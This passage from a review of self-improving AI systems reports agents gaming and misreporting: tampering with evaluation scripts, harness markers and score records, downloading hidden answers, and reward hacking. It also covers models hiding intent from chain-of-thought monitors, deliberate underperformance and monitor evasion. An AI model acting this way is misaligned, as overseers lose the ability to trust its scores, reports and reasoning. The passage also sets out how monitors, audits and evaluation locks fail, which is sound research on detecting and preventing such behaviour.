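The repair was helpful, but it also changed the measurement. The same solution, passing nine of ten test cases, would have scored 0 with the old script but could score 0.9 with the repaired one. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the gain from 0.703 to 0.778 came from this change. The repair also shows that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, so a harmful edit might have been able to affect it too.

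### How a private test wears out

The private tasks in AIDE² are not a held-out test in the strict sense, because their scores determine which edits are selected. The agent that writes the edits also sees these scores. Each score gives it a little information about the private tasks, so over many rounds the edits can come to fit them.

Suppose a private test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. The sets score about 50% on average, but picking the best one, as in the earlier example of noisy edits, gives a score of about 54%.

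Using the scores to design a new submission is much more effective. Suppose the same person reverses every answer in each set that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 sets by majority vote on each question. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on this particular test, by about 1.3 points on average. The vote adds up these small advantages, and the combined answers score about 60%. On new questions they would score 50%. For k sets of answers and n questions, the bias is approximately

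(1/π) × √(k/n)

as long as k is much smaller than n. Picking the best of k sets gives a bias that grows only with √(log k / n).

Something similar could happen unintentionally in a self-improving system if the outer loop kept many small edits that each happened to help on a few of the private tasks. But the majority vote is close to a worst case. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied leaderboards for machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. They showed that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k, but they found little overfitting in the submissions to a real Kaggle competition.

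Blum and Hardt propose releasing a new score, rounded, only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. If the previous best is 70% and the margin is 2 points, a submission that scores 71.5% gets the reply "70%", and one that scores 72.3% gets "72%". With a margin of 5 points, almost all the random answer sets in the example above would get the same reply, so the majority vote could not favor the ones that scored better. Because a score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times, the team learns little from the replies, even over many submissions. The error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than √k does.

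This limit applies to one stream of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts submitting. An outer loop that kept a separate record of best scores for each lineage would presumably need test items in proportion to the number of lineages.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another remedy, Thresholdout. Applied to self-edits, it would compare each version's public and private scores. If they were close, it would report only the public score. If they differed by more than a threshold, it would report the private score with some random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget. Once the budget ran out, it would stop reporting scores. The threshold is also slightly random, so that nobody can work out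 the private score by probing the threshold.

An edit that generalises well therefore reveals almost nothing about the private tasks. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with n if the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this condition as a limitation and proposes a different way to test hypotheses.

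The proof guarantees accurate answers only for private sets much larger than an agent benchmark. Suppose designers want to test 100 edits with a budget of 10, and want every answer to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. The theorem guarantees this for a private set of about 55 million items. A smaller set may be enough, since Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Designers testing self-edits should therefore reveal as little as possible about the private scores and keep a final set of tasks that never influences the choice of edits. If they use that set to choose between two versions, they need a new final set.

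### How many tasks a small gain needs

A test can be completely secret and still be too small. Suppose two versions solve 50% and 52% of tasks, and the designers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

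where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen risks. This gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 tasks per version. With 500 tasks per version, the smallest gain the designers could detect this reliably is about 9 points.

Giving both versions the same tasks helps because tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison. If d is the share of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds, the bracket in the formula becomes d − (p₂ − p₁)².

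| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 970 |

The first row assumes the two versions' results are unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. Small edits usually leave most results unchanged, so the lower rows are more realistic for them. But language models behave somewhat randomly, so even two runs of the same version will disagree on some tasks. If a version has a 50% chance of passing a task, two attempts will differ half the time. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of runs.

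Pairing also helps when designers measure speed, because a computer's speed can vary over time. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes a harness edit that tells the agent to alternate between running the old and new versions whenever an apparent gain is close to the noise. A slowdown halfway through then affects both versions about equally.

### Do edited harnesses work on new tasks?

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) criticised much of the evidence for automatic harness editing. They object that earlier studies chose harnesses using the same benchmarks on which they reported their results, and didn't compare the gains with what the unedited system could achieve with more attempts. An outer loop runs the system many times on each task, so some of its apparent progress may come from the extra attempts.

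The experiment used three language models, a budget of five rounds, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, first when the models had to judge their own work and then when they could use the benchmark's tests.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
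| Five separate attempts, best one chosen | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each improving on the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness edited over five rounds for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness edited separately for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The right-hand column is somewhat unfair to the shared edited harness. When tests are available, five attempts allow the system to submit any attempt that passes, which a user can't do on a new task that has no tests. The left-hand column avoids this problem, and the edited harness still did slightly worse than the original. Five attempts also use five times as much compute on every future task, while a better harness has to be found only once. That would favor editing the harness if the edits worked on new tasks.

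Wang, Zhu and colleagues used 45 tasks to edit the harness and 10 to choose the best version, and held out 34 for a final test. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after editing. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. Each model ran the 34 tasks twice, so a change of this size is about one success in 68 attempts. The experiment rules out a large average gain but could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

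Other results are more favourable. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains for all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tested, both on the tasks used to propose edits and on a second set. The largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0%, is too large to attribute to chance. But its acceptance rule rejects an edit that improves one set at the expense of the other, so the second set influenced which edits were kept and is not strictly held out. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain on unseen tasks and AIDE²'s results on outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

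The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a simple harness is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks their models can solve, which leaves little for editing to improve. They found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 when the model kept refining its play under a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also edit the harness. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2. However, the model edited the harness separately for each game, so these results show that editing can help a system adapt to a task but don't show whether the same edits would help on other tasks.

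Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found that the gain also depends heavily on which model uses the edited harness. On three benchmarks, they tested different pairings of a model that writes the edits with a model that solves the tasks. Changing the writer made little difference, with the best and worst of seven writers at most 3.1 points apart on each benchmark. In one case, a small model with 9 billion parameters wrote essentially the same instructions as Claude Opus 4.6.

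Changing the solver mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best gain was 19.3 points for the mid-range Qwen3-235B, but only 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each gain is the best of three writers' results, so it is probably slightly too high. Opus, the strongest model, already solved most of the tasks it could. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, often failed to use the edits at all. On another benchmark, it opened the new instructions in only 25% of its attempts, compared with about 96% for the strong models, and it often stopped following them partway through.

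A held-out gain is specific to the model that produced it. If designers edit a harness with one model and later switch to another, they need to test the harness again. A held-out test can also miss a good edit, because the edit will show no gain if the model doesn't use it.

Lin and colleagues also tested a continually learning system on unseen tasks. The agent worked through a stream of tasks, and they scored its work on each one before the system used that task to edit the harness. Each task could therefore be used for both scoring and editing, but no edit was scored on the task that prompted it. The method doesn't provide a separate final test.

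### Harm that the test doesn't measure

Even a large, secret and unused test can't reveal harm to properties that it doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known test collection that the developers used to check it. It then passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones.

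Nearly all of the gap came from programs that contained errors. A C compiler should reject such programs, but this one accepted a program that gave three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that declared the same variable twice. The tests used in development had checked only that correct programs gave correct results. The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests on valid programs that combined features.

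The same can happen with a self-edit. AIDE²'s grade didn't measure reward hacking, so the outer loop would have accepted the same seven rewrites even if the hacking rate on kernels had risen from 32% to 55% instead of falling.

Holding out more tasks of the same kind doesn't help expose a false improvement. If the compiler's developers had kept half of their 900 programs secret, the compiler would probably have passed those too.

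## Can a false improvement be found by inspecting the edit or the model's reasoning?

Inspecting an edit can reveal tampering that a held-out test misses, at least when the edit changes code. Language models now find most of the tampering that researchers plant in harness changes, but they raise enough false alarms that the rate of tampering in real systems remains very uncertain. Changes to a model's weights are harder to inspect because nobody can read their effect from the numbers. For both kinds of edit, a model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat, but when a false improvement is unplanned, there is no such plan to reveal.

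### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang and colleagues audited self-improving agents one harness change at a time, where a harness change is all the edits a system makes to its harness in one iteration. They labeled each case of tampering by its functional role and the obligation it violated.

The functional role is the part of the loop where the tampering acts. Execution runs a version of the agent, and evaluation turns its output into scores. Selection determines which versions to keep. Recording saves the results, and propagation supplies code, memory or records to later versions.

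The table gives the seven obligations, with an illustration of how an edit could violate each.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The harness counts any answer in the right format as correct |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | The harness saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
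| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | The harness reports the best of three runs instead of the average |
| Authorisation and access | The system stays within its permissions | The agent opens a file of test answers |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files and settings keep their contents | An edit rewrites a protected test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | A new version's record contains its parent's score |
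| Completeness | Every required item is present | The average leaves out tasks that crashed |

The labels do not depend on the model's intent or on whether the change raised the score. There is a case for counting a provenance error that has no effect today, because it could distort a later round of selection. But this means a change can be labeled as tampering without being a false improvement.

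### How well auditors find planted tampering

Real harness changes have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted tampering in recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, its extension HyperAgents, and AFlow, which searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model.

GPT-5.6 Sol added one to five pairs of edits to each change. Each pair has a tampered edit and a benign one, written for the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. For example, in the code that averages the harness's scores, the tampered edit might skip tasks that timed out, while the benign one counts them as failures. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor can't identify the tampered edit just by recognising Sol's style.

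In one task, the auditors judged specific lines that the researchers pointed out. In the other, they had to find the tampered lines among all the edits in the change. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Auditor | Accuracy on specified lines | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
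| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for auditing | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, so the best auditors are good at judging code that someone has pointed out to them. Finding that code themselves is harder. The fine-tuned Qwen model found almost as much tampering as Claude Opus 5, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

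### What the audit found in real systems

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Luna audit published runs from five systems. These were the three systems above, plus ADAS, which designs new agents, and ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their working files but don't evolve their harness. They chose Luna mainly for its price, since searching the whole test set for tampered lines cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

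| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No lineage available |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over several runs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100. These figures probably exclude the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers, because that edit came from a side experiment and the audit covered only the main runs.

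Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most changes in some systems involve tampering. But Luna's error rates make this hard to conclude. Luna flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. If false alarms are independent and a change contains n benign edits, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

A change made up of ten benign edits would therefore have a 48% chance of being flagged. False alarms alone would produce AFlow's flag rate if its changes contained about 3 benign edits each, the Darwin Gödel Machine's if they contained about 15, and HyperAgents' if they contained about 20. The systems' rates could differ partly because some change more code at a time than others.

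Luna also misses about a quarter of tampered edits, which pushes the estimate the other way. Let p be the share of changes that contain exactly one tampered edit, with the rest containing none, and let q = 0.937ⁿ be the chance that the benign edits raise no alarm. The share of changes that Luna flags is then

F = 1 − q(1 − 0.749p)

Setting F to 0.631, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate, and solving for p gives the following results.

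| Benign edits per change | Clean changes that Luna would flag | Implied share with real tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 81% |
| 5 | 28% | 65% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% |
| 15 | 62% | 3% |

The 63.1% could arise whether most changes contain tampering or almost none do. The table may exaggerate the false alarms, because Sol wrote the benign edits to resemble tampering, and Luna may flag ordinary edits less often. But the 6.3% covers only the planted edits and excludes any false alarms on the rest of a change, because nobody had labelled that code.

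The figures for the best agents have the same problem. With ten benign edits per change, Luna would raise 0.63 false alarms per change on average, so a lineage of six clean changes would produce about 3.8 false findings, slightly more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 3.5.

Using the same model family to plant and audit edits is another weakness. If GPT-5.6 models all tend to overlook some kind of tampering, Sol won't plant it and Luna won't find it, which would make the 74.9% too high for real runs. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the GPT models, so a shared style probably didn't help Luna much. But every auditor reviewed edits that Sol planted, so the comparison doesn't cover any tampering that Sol overlooked.

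Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand. Even if all the findings were correct, they would not show how much of each system's gain was false. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned recording, and a change to an agent's logs does not necessarily affect a score that comes from the benchmark's own tests. The breakdown by role is also uncertain, because Luna named the right role for only about 54% of the tampering it found among the planted edits.

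The audit is more useful for deciding which edits people should check. A reviewer who starts with the flagged lines has far less to read, but would miss the quarter or so of tampered edits that Luna doesn't flag.

### Locking and logging the evaluation files

Designers can also prevent some tampering by protecting the files that determine the score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this on agents that write machine learning programs. Each agent worked in a folder containing a training program, an evaluation script and the data. The system logged which files the programs read and kept a hash of the evaluation script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the evaluation was locked, the system calculated the score with a clean copy of the script stored elsewhere.

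Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that tried both to alter the evaluation script and to read test data during training. The results were the same for both language models they used.

| Protection | Altering the script succeeds | Reading test data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluation locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

They then told agents to improve the score, without suggesting any attack. These agents edited the evaluation in half the episodes and never read the test data during training. Locking the evaluation reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero and increased the median running time by about 25–31%.

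The 50% tampering rate is weak evidence of how often agents cheat. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, were small and old. Any patch to the evaluation script counted as attempted tampering, so an honest repair like AIDE²'s fix for a crashing scorer would have counted too. The rate was also 50% for each model, and each model's episodes were split equally between two types of agent, so it could be that one type always edited the script and the other never did. The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, but the control agent made no edits, so this doesn't show how often they would flag honest edits.

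The evidence for locking itself is stronger, because a clean copy of the script gives the right score whatever the agent's motive was. But locking protects only what the designers lock. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers from its own harness, a hash of the scoring code would not have detected the change.

*BenchShield* (2026) describes two other failures, even though the verifier was isolated from the agent. In one, the submitted work switched off a check that the verifier depended on. In the other, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public source and submitted a correct result. Comparing that result with the reference answers couldn't show where it came from, but a log of network access might, if the designers kept one.

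### Comparing many attempts

A hack may be easier to recognise next to honest attempts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave language models transcripts of coding sessions, either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. Their dataset, TRACE, has 517 transcripts, 249 of them harmless, and is described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts on request, and three software engineers checked them.

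GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. The paper defines this "Detection Rate" as a macro F1 score, although it sometimes describes the rate as the share of hacks detected. An F1 score combines the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The macro version averages this with the equivalent score for harmless transcripts.

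A detector's score on TRACE can differ widely from the share of hacks it catches. With TRACE's mix of transcripts, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A detector that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught 35%. These catch rates are illustrative, not GPT-5.2's actual ones. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this pattern on single transcripts, raising no false alarms and catching very few hacks. It improved the most in groups of ten, by 34 points.

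An outer loop already produces groups of attempts by running many versions on the same tasks, so this method would be easy to add. It would probably work best early in a run, because a hack no longer stands out once most versions have inherited it. Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors identified the type of hack more accurately when a larger share of the group was harmless.

The detectors were much better at identifying altered tests than hacks that can only be recognized from context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. They also tended to accept a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted it, or if the agent had been open about it. This could be a problem for auditing self-edits, because an edit can come with a plausible explanation, as the one that removed the markers did.

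### Why changes to weights are harder to inspect

A reviewer can read everything that SEAL's model writes for its own training and check it for false statements or guesses at the test questions. But the reviewer can't tell from the text how training on it will change the model. Training on the same text can teach the model a passage at one learning rate and severely damage the model at a higher one, and the text doesn't show which earlier passages the model will forget.

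Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, describe changes in weights as "not generally interpretable". They note that the training data can suggest how a model might have changed, but is often unavailable or too large to work with. SEAL's small training set avoids both problems, so the remaining difficulty is predicting what the model will learn from it.

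Changes to prompts fall somewhere in between. Anyone can read a new line in a prompt, but its effect depends on how the model responds to it, as with Wahi's prompt change.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has produced some early methods for inspecting weight changes. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on fine-tuned models whose changes they already knew. When they attached the adapter to a newly fine-tuned model, that model could describe how it had changed. They showed this in two proof-of-concept settings, in which models reported hidden behaviours and summarised newly learned facts. A self-edit would be a harder test because nobody knows all of its side effects in advance, so the description couldn't be fully checked.

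*Diff Mining* (2026) compares what the original and fine-tuned models predict for the next word. For a word v after a text x, it calculates

Δ = (fine-tuned model's score for v after x) − (original model's score for v after x)

and combines these differences over many texts to find the words that the fine-tuned model has come to favour. If a self-edit had taught a model a grader's preferred vocabulary, those words might appear near the top of the list. A person would still have to decide whether they reflected better answers or a hack.

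*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trains a classifier to recognise hacking from activations, the numbers that a network computes as it writes. This could catch a hack while the model is still writing it. But the classifier may miss a hack unlike its training examples, which is a particular concern if the system searches for new ways to score well.

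### Testing behaviour before and after an edit

Designers can't read a weight change directly, but they can run the same behavioural tests on the model before and after it. Shao and colleagues did this with models trained using Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Every model they tested became less safe after this self-training. They also trained two models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually, which a single test at the end could not have shown.

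The same kind of test works when the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B build a memory of strategies over three rounds of programming tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases after the change, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so a test that counted only successful harm would have missed more than half of the fall in refusals.

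*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps as they learned from experience. The success rate of harmful requests rose early and stayed high, even though all the experience came from harmless tasks. A reviewer checking the agents' memories for dangerous instructions would therefore have found none.

*SEABench* (2026) recorded 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by self-evolving agents (32%) and 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that had not evolved (24%). Task completion rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of change. The benchmark is designed to provoke failures, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use. Most of the failures would have occurred without any self-editing, so designers need the earlier test for comparison.

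Designers also have to choose which earlier version to compare with. Suppose each edit lowers the refusal rate by 0.3 points, and the designers reject any edit that lowers it by more than 1 point from the previous version. Even with perfect measurement, 100 such edits would all pass and together lower the rate by 30 points. If the designers also applied the 1-point limit to the total drop from the first version, the decline would stop after three edits.

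### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can monitor this text for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found that monitoring the reasoning caught reward hacking in coding tasks far better than monitoring actions alone. They also found that when training optimised a model against the monitor, the model learned to hide its intent.

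Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor can learn from reasoning. Let X be the task, Z the reasoning, and Y whether the output is a hack. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y to someone who already knows the task. If δ is the gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the task, for an ideal monitor, then

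0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information, even a perfect monitor can gain at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain much less because it misreads the reasoning or can't recognise a hack.

This kind of monitoring also works only if the model reasoned about the hack. If an edit raises the score by luck or by weakening an untested ability, the model may have sincerely expected an improvement, and its reasoning will reflect that expectation.

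### When reasoning becomes less revealing

Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, using a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The reward also depended on a monitor's assessment of the model's reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the checker.

A self-editing system could create the same pressure without including the monitor in its reward formula. Suppose a model proposes 100 edits, 10 of which are hacks, and its reasoning openly describes 5 of those hacks. If the monitor catches those 5 and the outer loop discards them, the remaining 95 edits include 5 undisclosed hacks. Training the model to imitate the successful edits that remain, including their reasoning, would then reinforce undisclosed hacks but not disclosed ones. Designers can avoid this by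 using the monitor to investigate a run and fix the test, while keeping its verdicts out of the reward and the choice of training data. But the system may then keep proposing hacks that the designers already know about.

Anwar and colleagues tried to preserve the signal by adding a reward for reasoning that is closely linked to the output. They generated 16 attempts per problem and calculated, for each one,

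Î = log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | reasoning) over all 16 attempts)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average over the group, Î is log 4, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely whatever the reasoning, Î is zero, which suggests that the reasoning does not influence the output. They report that this reward prevented the model from disguising its reasoning, even when they trained it against a monitor, and also reduced hacking. However, their theory shows that a link between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the reasoning could closely determine the output without revealing whether the output is a hack.

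Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can also become less informative without any pressure from a monitor. Khursheed and colleagues taught a model a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. The model still learned to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks than of the original model's. One reason may be that it hacked on some tasks where hacks are harder to spot. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. A monitor that accepts such arguments could miss the violation.

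Developers have also seen monitorability decline in their most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

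OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending its design, which could eventually make models' reasoning completely unreadable.

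OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitors in that simulation relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Finding out how much of the drop reflects better behaviour requires a check that doesn't depend on the reasoning, and OpenAI calls for such auditing methods.

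A self-improving system would face this problem every time it changed its weights or the prompts that shape its reasoning. A monitor may catch a different share of hacks in the next version, so designers would need to keep retesting it on known hacks.
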